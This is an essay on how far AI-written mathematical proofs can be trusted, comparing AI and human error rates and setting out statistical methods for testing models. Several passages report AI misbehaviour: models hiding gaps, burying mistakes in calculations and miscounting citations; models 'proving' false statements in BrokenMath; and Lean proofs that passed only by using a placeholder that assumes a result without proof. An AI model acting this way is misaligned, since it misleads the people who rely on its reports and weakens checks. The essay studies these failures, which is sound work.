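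For the second round, in June, the organizers ran the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they gave four systems one try at each of ten problems, with a limit of 24 hours. They labeled the resulting 39 submissions with animal names to hide which system had written them, and at least two specialists refereed each one. The possible grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. A referee who was unsure between minor and major revisions had to choose minor if a mathematician in the field could fix the flaw so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction.

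Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing grade, meaning minor revisions or better. Different systems passed on different problems, so, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, this is not a 70% score for any one system. ProofCouncil, a harness from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed on six. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that another of the system's submissions needed major revisions and that referees rejected two. The system submitted nothing for the tenth problem because it repeatedly timed out. It failed on 40% of the problems, and 33% of the nine answers it submitted were wrong or badly incomplete.

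These problems were harder than a typical request to a chatbot. Before choosing them, the organizers tried them on several models, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for up to 30 minutes each, and no model solved any of the ten problems in the final set. The results are therefore a useful guide to new research problems but too pessimistic for routine ones. The referees also noticed that the AI solutions often treated routine steps in great detail but hurried past the hardest ones, sometimes citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result.

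The third round, whose results came out on 14 October, is the best current source for a starting estimate. Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1. A wrong solution could lose points, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero, so there was a reason not to bluff. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the number of problems, out of ten, on which each system scored at least 0.5, the mark for a correct answer:

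| System | Correct | Failures per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 30% |
| MerLean | 4 | 60% |
| Siege (running Claude Opus 5.5) | 3 | 70% |
| Humanize (open-weight) | 0 | 100% |

Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of its five submissions right. Its failure rate was therefore 70% per attempt, but its error rate was 40% per claimed answer. For the other systems, the table gives only an upper limit on errors per claimed answer, since some of their failures may have been blanks or admitted partial results.

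Ten problems are too few to measure a failure rate precisely. Three failures in ten are consistent with a true rate from 11% to 60% (a 95% interval), and one failure in ten with a rate from 2% to 40%. The problems and the scoring both changed between June and October, so ProofCouncil's rise from six correct answers to nine suggests progress but doesn't establish it. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two rounds because of these changes.

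### Open problems and old theorems

The error rate also depends a lot on the question. In an early 2026 study of hard problems, DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 posed by Paul Erdős. Liu credits it with solving four open ones autonomously, or 0.6% of the 700. As with OpenAI's 4,000 problems, readers can't judge from a low success rate per attempt how far to trust an answer that the system does offer.

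The Erdős problems also show that a correct answer may be less significant than it seems. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of them, and another AI system formalized the proofs in Lean. One of the problems, number 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Number 728 was open, but it was minor and could be solved with known methods. A base rate for correct answers can therefore include answers that aren't new, so anyone who needs a new result also has to search the literature.

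Theorems proved more than two thousand years ago are at the easy end. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only the definitions, postulates and earlier propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the full set three times. An AI judge sorted the proofs, and two experts then reviewed all those it had marked wrong and a sample of those that differed from Euclid's approach. They confirmed errors in 26 of the 1,395 proofs, or 1.9%. The model retried these under the same rules and eventually corrected all the errors.

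The true rate may be a little higher, because the experts didn't review the proofs that followed Euclid's approach, which were about 70% of the total. The AI judge found no errors in 465 proofs from each of two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but no human checked them. Euclid's proofs were almost certainly in the training data of all three models.

Errors seem to be more common on harder propositions, so a second attempt at the same proof isn't completely independent of the first. Li and colleagues call the errors incidental because no proposition went wrong in all three runs. But their counts imply that four propositions went wrong in two of the three, when the expected number would be about 0.5 if errors fell at random across the 465 propositions. The propositions that went wrong also had longer human proofs, averaging 755 words against 314 for the whole book.

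### AI and human figures side by side

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) provides another error rate for human mathematics. A team translated theorems from 50 papers in the *Annals*, one of the field's top journals, into Lean and had AI systems look for mismatches. In 7 of the 50 papers (14%), the printed theorem was false because it lacked an assumption, although most of the missing assumptions were trivial. Strictly speaking, these errors are fatal, but a specialist would often supply such an assumption without noticing.

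| Results | Stage of selection | Any error | Claim unproved or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, First Proof, October 2026 | all problems posed | not given | up to 3 of 10 |
| ProofCouncil, First Proof, June 2026 | answers submitted | not given | 3 of 9 |
| Siege, First Proof, October 2026 | answers submitted | not given | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on Euclid | all propositions | 26 of 1,395 | not graded |
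| OpenAI's October manuscripts | released | 17 of 722 revised or withdrawn | at least 3 of 722 |
| Eleven OpenAI preprints | released, then closely reviewed | 11 of 11 | no main conclusion |
| OpenAI's August results | released with Lean certificates | not counted | none confirmed in 10 |
| Papers that Bergman reviewed | refereed and published | 28 of 84 (serious errors) | 11 of 84 false, perhaps more unproved |
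| *Annals* papers | refereed and published | not counted | 7 of 50, mostly trivial |

The fairest comparison in the table is between the eleven preprints and Bergman's 84 papers, because in both cases someone read finished papers with unusual care. Every AI paper had a mistake, compared with a third of the human ones. But only the human papers had been refereed, and Lamport's count of Bergman's reviews included only serious errors, while a "nontrivial" mistake may be a lower bar. None of the AI papers had a false result, compared with 13% of the human papers, but that difference could easily be luck. At a rate of 13%, a set of eleven papers would have no false results about one time in five.

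Comparing 3 in 722 with Bergman's third would be very unfair to human authors, because the first figure comes from the first day after a release and the second from line-by-line reading. Comparing First Proof with published papers would be unfair to AI systems, since mathematicians usually don't publish proofs that fail, while First Proof counts every failure. Human first drafts would be a better comparison. The organizers of the second round nearly had one, because a referee read each human solution before the test and the authors revised some of them in response, but the organizers don't report how many of those drafts had errors.

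The right starting estimate depends on how the result reached the reader. If a leading system has just answered a research-level question and nobody has filtered its answers, the third round of First Proof suggests about a 70% chance that the answer is correct, though anything from 40% to 90% is defensible. The estimate should be far lower for a weaker system.

About 90% confidence is reasonable for the main claim of a prominent result that a leading company has chosen to release. None of the 21 main results in OpenAI's August set and the eleven preprints has failed, though a true failure rate of 13% would still produce no failures about one time in twenty. Confidence in the proof as first posted should be much lower, because it will probably need at least one correction.

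## Whether AI mathematics should be held to the same standard as a paper

A starting estimate of about 90% puts the main claim of a prominent AI result roughly level with published research. Of the papers Bergman reviewed, 87% had no false result. If the two are wrong about equally often, it may seem inconsistent to trust one more than the other. People who defend relying on AI mathematics often argue along these lines:

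1. Published mathematics contains errors, some of them fatal.
2. People rely on it anyway, taking more care when an error is likelier or would cost more.
3. People can measure how often AI systems are wrong, and for some kinds of result the rate may be as low as for published papers.
4. So AI results deserve the same skepticism as published papers, and no more.

The evidence for the first premise is solid. The second is true of careful readers but not of all readers, and the third seems to hold for at least some collections of results. But the conclusion also depends on a premise that usually goes unstated, that two sources with the same error rate deserve the same trust.

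### Why no proof is certain

The strongest form of the argument starts from reasoning in general. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume granted that the rules of mathematics are certain, but pointed out that people make mistakes when they apply them. Anyone who has just proved something should therefore ask how often their reasoning has misled them before. The answer is a probability, so Hume concluded that "all knowledge degenerates into probability".

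Hume thought mathematicians already behave as if this were so. Their confidence in a new proof grows each time they go over it, grows more when friends approve, and is highest when scholars generally agree. Similarly, merchants with long accounts don't rely only on the accountant's skill, but set the accounts out so that the total is more reliable than the person who added it up.

On this view, mathematicians and language models are both sources with track records. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, calls mathematicians' claim that theirs is the one subject with absolute proof "a convenient lie". Fallibility alone is then no reason to treat AI differently.

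Hume went on to argue that our estimate of our own reliability is fallible too, so we should discount our confidence again, and then again for that second estimate, until none is left. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the philosopher David Stove calling this "one of the worst arguments ever". The argument is flawed because doubt about an estimate need not lower it. Suppose I think I am right 90% of the time, but the true figure could equally well be 85% or 95%. The chance that I am right is the average of the two, which is still 90%. Only Hume's first step matters for AI mathematics, and this flaw doesn't affect it.

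Hume added that the probability depends on how intricate the question is. *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) calculates that if a proof has 1,000 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole proof has a 0.004% chance. The same arithmetic applies to people. For two thirds of 1,000-step papers to be free of serious errors, the proportion in Bergman's reviews, only about one step in 2,500 can be seriously wrong.

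### One bad paper in a hundred

Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers, imagines an AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, of which 99 are correct and one contains a mistake, perhaps a sign error deep in a calculation. Kontorovich would not rely on such a system because nothing marks the bad paper. A user would have to read all 100, which might be nearly as much work as writing them, and could still miss the mistake. Kontorovich argues that raising the accuracy to 99.999% wouldn't help, because in mathematics "a non-zero error rate creates an unusable tool".

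The argument from human fallibility does refute that last claim, because every source has a non-zero error rate, and if that made a source unusable, nobody could use the published literature or their own proofs. Mathematicians have knowingly accepted about this much risk. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Riehl recalls in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* that twelve referees spent four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but could not check all the computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005. The remaining doubt still mattered enough that a formal version followed in 2014, after more than a decade of work according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

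Greater accuracy also helps more than Kontorovich allows. If errors are independent and each paper has a 99% chance of being correct, someone who builds on ten papers has a 90% chance that all of them are correct, and someone who builds on 69 has a 50% chance. If each paper has a 99.999% chance, someone could build on a thousand and still have a 99% chance that all of them are correct.

Kontorovich has a better argument, though. Kontorovich accepts the objection that 99% is already better than the published literature, but replies that readers of human papers can pick up signs of reliability, such as the quality of the exposition, the use of standard techniques, the handling of edge cases and whether the claims seem plausible given known results. A hundred papers a day from one system don't differ in these ways, Kontorovich says, so a reader has to suspect them all equally.

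One source can be far more useful than another with the same error rate if its wrong papers tend to look doubtful. Suppose two sources each produce 100 papers, 10 of them wrong. From the first source, 80 papers look sound and 20 look doubtful, and nine of the 10 wrong papers are among the doubtful ones. From the second, all 100 look equally sound. Someone who uses only sound-looking papers runs a 1.25% risk of error per paper with the first source and 10% with the second. A careful reader could find nine of the first source's wrong papers by reading the 20 doubtful ones, but finding nine of the second's would mean reading about 83 papers on average.

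### The smell of a proof

In human papers, the "smell" that Klowden and Tao describe includes both good prose and a sense of why the argument works, including which part matters most, which ideas are new and which steps are routine. A proof with a clear strategy is also more robust, because if a misplaced sign breaks it, someone who understands the strategy can probably repair it.

The quality of the writing used to help readers judge whether a proof was sound, but "AI has broken that signal", Terence Tao told Live Science (*'Proof by intimidation'*). Klowden and Tao note that a model can produce a proof that looks flawless but asserts somewhere in the middle that all odd numbers are prime.

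This loss is real but easy to overstate, because wrong human proofs can be very convincing. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) points to the many attempts to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from his other postulates, which cannot be done. Leading geometers from Ptolemy to Legendre produced short, elegant proofs that were all wrong. Some are still so persuasive that a standard edition of Euclid uses italics and marginal notes to keep readers from being misled.

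Editors and referees also apply the smell test before a paper is published, and a third of the papers in Bergman's reviews still had serious errors. That figure already reflects part of the test's benefit, so a reader who starts from it shouldn't count that part again.

Only one of the signs on Kontorovich's list, the exposition, is mainly about writing, so a reader can still check whether an AI proof handles the edge cases and whether its theorem fits with what is already known. AI proofs also have their own warning signs. The First Proof referees noticed that AI solutions tended to rush the hardest steps, and Daniel Litt told Scientific American that models cite known results as if they were stronger than they are. Experts may learn to spot these habits, although what they learn from one model may not apply to the next. Neither Kontorovich nor Klowden and Tao estimate how often readers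 catch errors by smell, so the size of the loss is unknown.

### Mistakes that are hard to see

Kontorovich quotes a related worry from Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of formal verification. Buzzard feels less motivated to read an AI-written paper properly because it was written by a system aiming for plausibility rather than by someone who believed the argument was true. He says such a system will hide any gap in the argument to reach the result. Litt makes the same complaint and adds that a model may bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of the First Proof team found some answers hard to judge because they contained mistakes that nobody who understood the words would make.

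This objection doesn't depend on a model intending to deceive anyone. When developers train a model to produce convincing proofs, or an agent discards every draft in which its own referee finds a mistake, the wrong proofs that remain will tend to be convincing. Equally careful reading may then catch fewer errors in an AI proof than in a human one.

That alone would break the link between equal error rates and equal trust. Suppose 90% of the proofs from each source are correct. A reader rejects 70% of the wrong human proofs but only 40% of the wrong AI proofs, and mistakenly rejects 10% of the correct ones from either source. A human proof that passes has a 96% chance of being correct, and an AI proof that passes has a 93% chance. The AI proof needs a further check to catch up. (I made up these catch rates.)

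Human mistakes can be very hard to find as well. Roos's false theorem lasted 41 years, and he presumably believed it. De Millo and colleagues describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, which were full of complicated calculation, and neither could find a mistake in the other's, though each had a strong reason to look for one. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group's proof supported the American result.

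Litt and Abouzaid were also describing models from early 2026. By October the best system was getting nine of First Proof's ten problems right. Their remarks are still useful advice about where to look for mistakes, namely in long calculations and citations. But I doubt they are a good guide to how often the newest systems make these mistakes.

### Records and certificates

Other evidence, such as a measured record of accuracy, can make up for lost signs. Hume asked reasoners to consult a similar history of their own mistakes. Few mathematicians could produce one, but it is fairly easy to produce for an AI system, because someone can give the same version hundreds of problems and have experts mark the answers. The record may not carry over to a new kind of problem.

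The other is a certificate, such as a proof checked in Lean. Kontorovich would happily use an AI system that produced only ten papers a year if each came with a formal proof and a formal statement that Kontorovich could read and confirm. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* explains that a certificate is appealing because people have to trust only the checker, not the model's reasoning. But the same survey mentions an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs that had compiled in Lean, because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result without proof. So a certificate needs some inspection before anyone relies on it.

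### One source, many papers

A low error rate is less reassuring if the errors come all at once. Suppose 100 results each have a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one result is wrong, but almost no chance that ten are. If all 100 depend on the same doubtful lemma, there is a 99% chance that they are all fine and a 1% chance that they are all wrong. The risk is the same in both cases for someone who uses a single result, but not for someone who builds a library on all 100. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) calls the second case a "Single Point of Collapse". DeMillo and Lipton, who wrote it, fear this most for libraries of machine-checked mathematics, because one false statement in a formal system can be used to prove anything.

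The sign error behind OpenAI's three withdrawals was a small example of this. But human errors spread in the same way, as Agélas's borrowed identity showed. A whole community can also share a mistaken assumption. DeMillo and Lipton cite Euler's formula, which says that for a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. For a picture frame the answer is 0. Euler had assumed, without saying so, that solids have no holes, and mathematicians took about a hundred years to settle on a definition that excluded such cases. Once someone finds one error, though, others with the same source can be quick to trace.

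Producing proofs in large volume also makes it less likely that each one will be tested by use. When many people have used a theorem for ten years without running into a contradiction, that is a good reason to believe it. None of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had this support on the day they appeared, and most may never get it, because readers have limited time. DeMillo and Lipton compare the release to industrial pollution. Klowden and Tao add that when proofs took years of painful effort, people mostly worked on problems that others cared about, so a proof was more likely to find readers.

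A new AI manuscript should therefore be compared with a human preprint from the same week, since nobody has used either one yet. Some older human papers have had few readers too. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam that people were publishing 200,000 theorems a year, and say that most of them were ignored. An obscure theorem from 1975 may have drawn no complaints only because nobody has read it.

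Some mathematicians also object that nobody takes responsibility for an AI result. OpenAI listed itself as the sole author of its October papers, and DeMillo and Lipton accuse it of avoiding the scrutiny that comes with presenting work to other mathematicians. As a test, they suggest that OpenAI choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send somebody to explain the proof and take questions. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a paper about proofs found with AI guidance, holds that authors remain responsible for every statement, proof and reference in their AI-assisted work, and that referees shouldn't have to find basic gaps the authors could have found themselves.

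That rule seems reasonable and would probably lower the error rate, since people check more carefully when they have a reputation to lose. Companies have reputations too, and OpenAI did publish its withdrawals. Human authors aren't always so accountable, as Theodore Hill's long struggle to publish counterexamples shows. Once the error rate is known, a missing author matters mostly because there may be nobody to ask about an unclear step and nobody who feels obliged to fix it.

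Equal error rates, then, justify equal starting estimates of correctness. They don't justify equal trust after a quick read, because the same reading may reveal less about an AI proof, or equal trust in a hundred results from one system. The second premise's rule, to take care in proportion to the likelihood and seriousness of an error, applies to both kinds of mathematics, but it will usually require more checking for an AI manuscript without a certificate than for a refereed paper.

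### True, justified and understood

Some critics would be unhappy with an AI proof even if they were sure it was correct. A reader can ask whether a theorem is true, whether they are justified in believing it, and whether they understand why it is true. Separating these questions helps clarify what the critics object to.

People can be justified in believing a true theorem without understanding why it is true. Someone who relied on the four-colour theorem in 1885 believed something true and had decent grounds for it, since experts had accepted Kempe's proof, but anyone who thought that proof explained the theorem was mistaken. A newer case is Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was 17 million lines of Lean that no human had read through, according to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore,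 2026) reports that the day after the proof's release, two organizations behind Lean and its main library announced that they had "full confidence" in it. So the theorem was true and people were justified in believing it, but Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett, could still say that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were writing mainly about justification. They describe a proof as a message that a mathematician tries out on colleagues, circulates as a draft and submits to referees. If it survives, other people restate it, generalize it and use it. Belief in the proof grows along the way, much as Hume described. They thought formal verification of computer programs could never work like this, because nobody can really read a long formal proof, so people must either believe it blindly or not at all. The four-colour theorem has since provided a counterexample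 in mathematics. According to Live Science, confidence in its computer-assisted proof grew gradually after 1977, and a simpler proof in 1997 and a machine-checked one in 2005 brought almost universal acceptance.

DeMillo and Lipton's 2026 paper mixes two of the questions. They ask who checks that the formal definitions mean what they should, and who checks the checker. Both are good questions about justification. But they treat the second as an infinite regress that leaves a certificate no better than dogma. This argument fails in the same way as Hume's regress, because possible bugs in the checker and the compiler underneath it don't reduce confidence to nothing. DeMillo and Lipton also cite OpenAI's withdrawals as evidence that its whole pipeline is fragile. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean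 code, so the withdrawals are not evidence against the papers that did.

Their remaining question is what use an unreadable proof would be even if it were perfect, and it concerns understanding. They say that a certificate conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. For a student hoping to learn a new technique, that bit is worth very little. An engineer whose software depends on the theorem may need nothing else. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, is closer to the engineer's position, and values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. (DeMillo and Lipton attribute this article to Tao, but it was a guest post on Tao's blog.)

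Weatherall and Wolfson acknowledge that justification isn't their main subject. They discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher Yehuda Rav, in which an oracle gives the right answer to any mathematical question. Rav thought this would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent new methods and concepts while looking for proofs. An oracle with a perfect record would still give its users excellent reason to believe its answers.

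De Toffoli and Duede connect the last two questions in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof can properly justify a mathematical belief only if people can understand and share it. Such a proof is special because each reader can, in principle, check it alone instead of taking someone's word for it. Their view implies that 17 million lines of code don't give people the kind of reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis that they want from a proof, but not that the hypothesis might be false.

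It is an attractive ideal, but most readers of most papers don't meet it. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians have to trust one another outside their own areas. Buzzard told Live Science about papers with 20 authors in which each author understands only one part and nobody understands the whole. With formal proofs, readers don't have to rely entirely on someone else's word. The science communicator Angela Collier joked about a Riemann proof so long that "you cannot check it". *When science communicators spread misinformation* (sunshowers, 2026) replied that people can, because systems like Lean are designed to separate checking a statement from understanding it. McBurnett downloaded the formal proofs in OpenAI's October release and ran checks on all of them, while admitting to not understanding any.

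Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, has the strictest standard. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In Friedman's view, knowing that a theorem is true requires studying it and becoming personally convinced. Friedman models this as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic, and sometimes the reader can play both parts. For example, anyone who tries hard to picture a straight line crossing a circle a third time will end up convinced that it can't. Lean can replace the skeptic, but a reader who sees only Lean's result misses the experience of becoming convinced.

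Friedman accepts that the result is true but doubts that believing it on Lean's authority counts as knowledge. By this standard, mathematicians don't know most of the theorems they cite. The standard may be healthy for researchers in their own field, but if people had to meet it before relying on a result, hardly anyone could rely on anything. Trusting Lean is an appeal to authority, as is trusting a journal, and it makes sense to judge any authority by how often it has been wrong.

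Understanding a proof is evidence that the theorem is true, so it matters even to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that to understand a result is to "make it fit in your brain" so well that you could work it out again from the idea. He doesn't need a calculator to reject the claim that 131 × 137 is four million, since the product of two odd numbers is odd. A mathematician who understands a proof in this way can notice when a step is wrong and can often see how to fix it. If nobody understands a proof yet, readers need other evidence, which they can get, for example, by rerunning the formal check and reading the formal statement closely.

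## Measuring a model's accuracy on mathematics

A reader who can't judge an AI proof by its style can still ask how often the system that wrote it gets similar problems right. This accuracy is a property of the system and the kind of problem, not of a single proof. It is the share of answers that would be correct if the system worked through a very large number of similar problems. Testers can't observe that share directly, but they can estimate it from a sample, as a factory estimates its defect rate. The estimate depends on how they choose the problems and mark the answers, but they don't need a theory of how the model reasons, or even to assume that it does.

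### Designing the test

A tester first has to choose a specific kind of problem, because a model's accuracy can vary widely between kinds. In *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave four models 253 exercises from a textbook on randomized algorithms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 66% overall, but 23 of 26 in one chapter and 6 of 28 in another. The overall figure would badly mislead someone whose problems resemble those in the latter chapter.

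The model version, prompt and tools also need to be held constant. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe MathArena, a platform that tests models on research mathematics, in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They found that the phrase "think step by step" in their prompt made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early, and its score rose significantly once they removed the phrase. On another set of problems, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50% when they let it run code up to 200 times instead of 20. It is best to test a model in the setup one plans to use.

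The next decision is what counts as an error. The tester has to say whether repairable errors count and what to do with problems on which the model gives up. In the textbook test, Grok 4 solved only half as many exercises as Claude (84 against 168), yet its proofs were about as trustworthy. If a "failed" attempt is one without a usable proof, Grok offered 120 proofs, of which 36 were wrong (30%). Claude offered 247, of which 79 were wrong (32%). (Claude's figures are sums over the chapters, because the printed totals don't add up to 253.)

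That textbook came out in 1995, so the models may have seen solutions to the exercises during training. MathArena reduces this risk by taking new problems from recent papers every month, running the models without internet access and retiring each set after three months. The tester's answers also have to be right, and choosing problems that models fail tends to pick out faulty ones. When the MathArena team collected competition problems that the best models couldn't solve, half of the 24 problems left at a late stage had something wrong with them.

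Graders shouldn't know which system wrote an answer, which is why First Proof gave its submissions animal names. Ideally, they also shouldn't know that a machine wrote it. When the MathArena team entered AI solutions in the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer competition for university students, the organizers didn't tell the jury that any of the entries came from an AI system.

### Asking for proofs of false statements

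Some of the problems should ask for a proof of a false statement. Any claimed proof must then be wrong, so the grader doesn't have to find the mistake. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) built such a test from 2025 competition problems. A model rewrote each problem as a plausible but false statement, and a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad refined the results. For example, a problem that asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root was changed to ask for a proof that all its roots are real.

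GPT-5 did best of the eleven models but still "proved" 29% of the 501 false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70%. On the proof problems, GPT-5 "proved" 21% of the false versions when it could solve the original problem and 47% when it couldn't. A test with easy false statements will therefore make a model look more reliable than it is on hard ones.

Newer models are much better at this. MathArena's version of the test uses claims that recent papers have refuted, such as disproved conjectures. On the August 2026 set, GPT-6 Astra didn't claim a proof in any of its 168 responses. It called the statement false in 77 of them and said it couldn't find a proof in the other 91.

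A model could also get a perfect record by never claiming to prove anything, so the test needs true statements as well. Dekoninck and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol 53 false statements and the 53 corresponding true ones, with two attempts at each:

| Response | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a full proof | 70 | 2 |
| Admitted an incomplete proof | 34 | 49 |
| Rejected the statement | 2 | 55 |

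The model was 35 times as likely to claim a proof when the statement was true as when it was false. With this likelihood ratio, a claimed proof raises even odds that the statement is true to 35:1, or a probability of 97%. If only one in ten of the statements someone poses is true, the probability after a claimed proof is about 80%.

These figures measure whether the model judged the truth of each statement correctly, not whether its proofs were valid. The paper doesn't report a check of the 70 proofs, and some may be invalid proofs of true theorems. All four wrong verdicts came from a single pair of statements, and in each case the model relied on a well-known result published in 1996 that the source paper had just refuted with a counterexample.

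### How much a small test can show

Suppose a model makes 2 errors on 40 problems. The obvious estimate of its error rate is 5%, but 40 problems can't pin the rate down. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for an observed error rate p on n problems:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With p = 0.05 and n = 40, the interval runs from 1.4% to 16.5%. If the true rate were 16.5%, the expected number of errors would be between six and seven, and the chance of two or fewer would be only about 3%.

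Many papers use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which fails when errors are rare. Here it would give −1.8% to 11.8%. MathArena also uses it and reports a range of 91.7% to 101.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on one set of final-answer questions. The score matches 55 correct answers out of 57, for which Wilson's formula gives 88% to 99%.

If a model makes no errors on n independent problems, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 3/n. This is because a model with error rate r gets all n problems right with probability (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. Forty correct answers with no errors give a bound of 7.5%. It takes about 300 to claim an error rate under 1%, and about 3,000 to claim one under 0.1%. If the model makes one error, the tester needs about 475 problems in total to claim a rate under 1%.

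These calculations assume independent trials, but repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent. GPT-6 Astra's 168 clean responses would give an upper bound of 1.8%, but there seem to have been three responses to each of 56 statements. Counting statements instead of responses gives a safer bound of 5.4%. Similarly, GPT-6.1 Sol's two false proofs in 106 responses both came from one statement out of 53, which gives an interval from 0.3% to 10%.

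Running a large test is cheap. GPT-6.1 Sol costs about a dollar per problem on MathArena, so 300 problems would cost roughly $320. Marking 300 research proofs would take a lot of expert work, since First Proof needed at least two specialists for each submission. Questions with a single final answer are easy to mark, but a correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct proof. One MathArena question asked for the best constant in a statement about directed graphs. The answer was 3/7, and none of the responses that gave it contained a correct proof that it was the best possible.

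### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Testers therefore often use an AI system to mark proofs, and they have to allow for its errors. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, human graders gave Claude Opus 4.6's solutions 47%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same solutions 66%.

Suppose a grader rejects 20% of a model's proofs. The rejected proofs are a mixture of wrong proofs that it caught and correct ones that it rejected by mistake:

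rejection rate = true error rate × catch rate + (1 − true error rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true error rate gives

true error rate = (rejection rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If the grader rejects 20% of all proofs, and it catches 60% of wrong proofs and rejects 5% of correct ones, the true error rate is (20 − 5)/(60 − 5), or about 27%. At that rate, 273 of 1,000 proofs would be wrong. The grader would reject about 164 of those and 36 of the 727 correct ones, which makes 200, or 20%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

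Correcting for the grader's mistakes can raise or lower the estimated error rate. This grader's rejection rate equals the true error rate when 11% of the proofs are wrong. It is too high for models that make fewer errors than that and too low for models that make more, so uncorrected scores make models look more alike than they are.

The tester has to estimate the grader's two rates from proofs that people have already marked, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include it. Write q for the rejection rate on n proofs, e for the corrected error rate, c for the catch rate measured on w wrong proofs, and f for the false-alarm rate measured on g correct ones. Then

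standard error = √(q(1 − q)/n + e²c(1 − c)/w + (1 − e)²f(1 − f)/g) / (c − f)

With 1,000 proofs to grade and 100 of each kind to measure the grader on, the 95% interval around 27% runs from about 19% to 36%. If the grader's rates were known exactly, it would run from 23% to 32%. Marking more proofs by hand to measure those rates more precisely would narrow the interval a lot, but running the grader on more proofs would barely change it.

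Sometimes a tester only needs to know whether a model's error rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into a limit on the number of proofs a grader rejects, with a margin for chance. If a model's error rate were exactly 10%, this grader would reject about 105 of 1,000 proofs. By the paper's formula, a tester who wants at most a 5% risk of wrongly passing such a model should pass it only if the grader rejects 68 or fewer. The paper also shows that if the grader is poor enough, the tester would learn more by using only the small set of proofs that people marked.

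The formula divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, so it is unstable when the two are close. With rates of 20% and 10%, each extra percentage point of rejections adds ten points to the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can then greatly magnify any mismatch between the proofs used to measure the grader and the proofs being graded. This is a serious worry in mathematics, because a grader measured on an older model's crude mistakes may miss a newer model's subtle ones. If the catch rate in the example were really 45%, the true error rate would be 37.5%. The tester should measure the grader on proofs from the model being tested.

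### A thousand steps at 99%

Kontorovich's figure of 0.004% for a proof of 1,000 steps is arithmetically correct, but it relies on several assumptions about how errors occur. It therefore doesn't show by itself that testing models on long proofs is pointless.

One assumption, which Kontorovich states openly, is that errors are independent. Suppose nine proofs in ten contain no errors, and an early mistake in the tenth makes a tenth of its steps wrong. On average, 99% of a proof's steps are correct, and 90% of the proofs are entirely correct. One can infer very little about the accuracy of whole proofs from the average accuracy of their steps without knowing how the errors cluster.

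The calculation also treats every step as equally risky. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small share of key tokens accounts for most of the risk of error in a model's output. Proofs are probably similar, since many of their steps are routine algebra or restated definitions. If 20 of a proof's 1,000 steps each have a 1% chance of error and the rest each have a 0.001% chance, the whole proof has an 81% chance of being correct.

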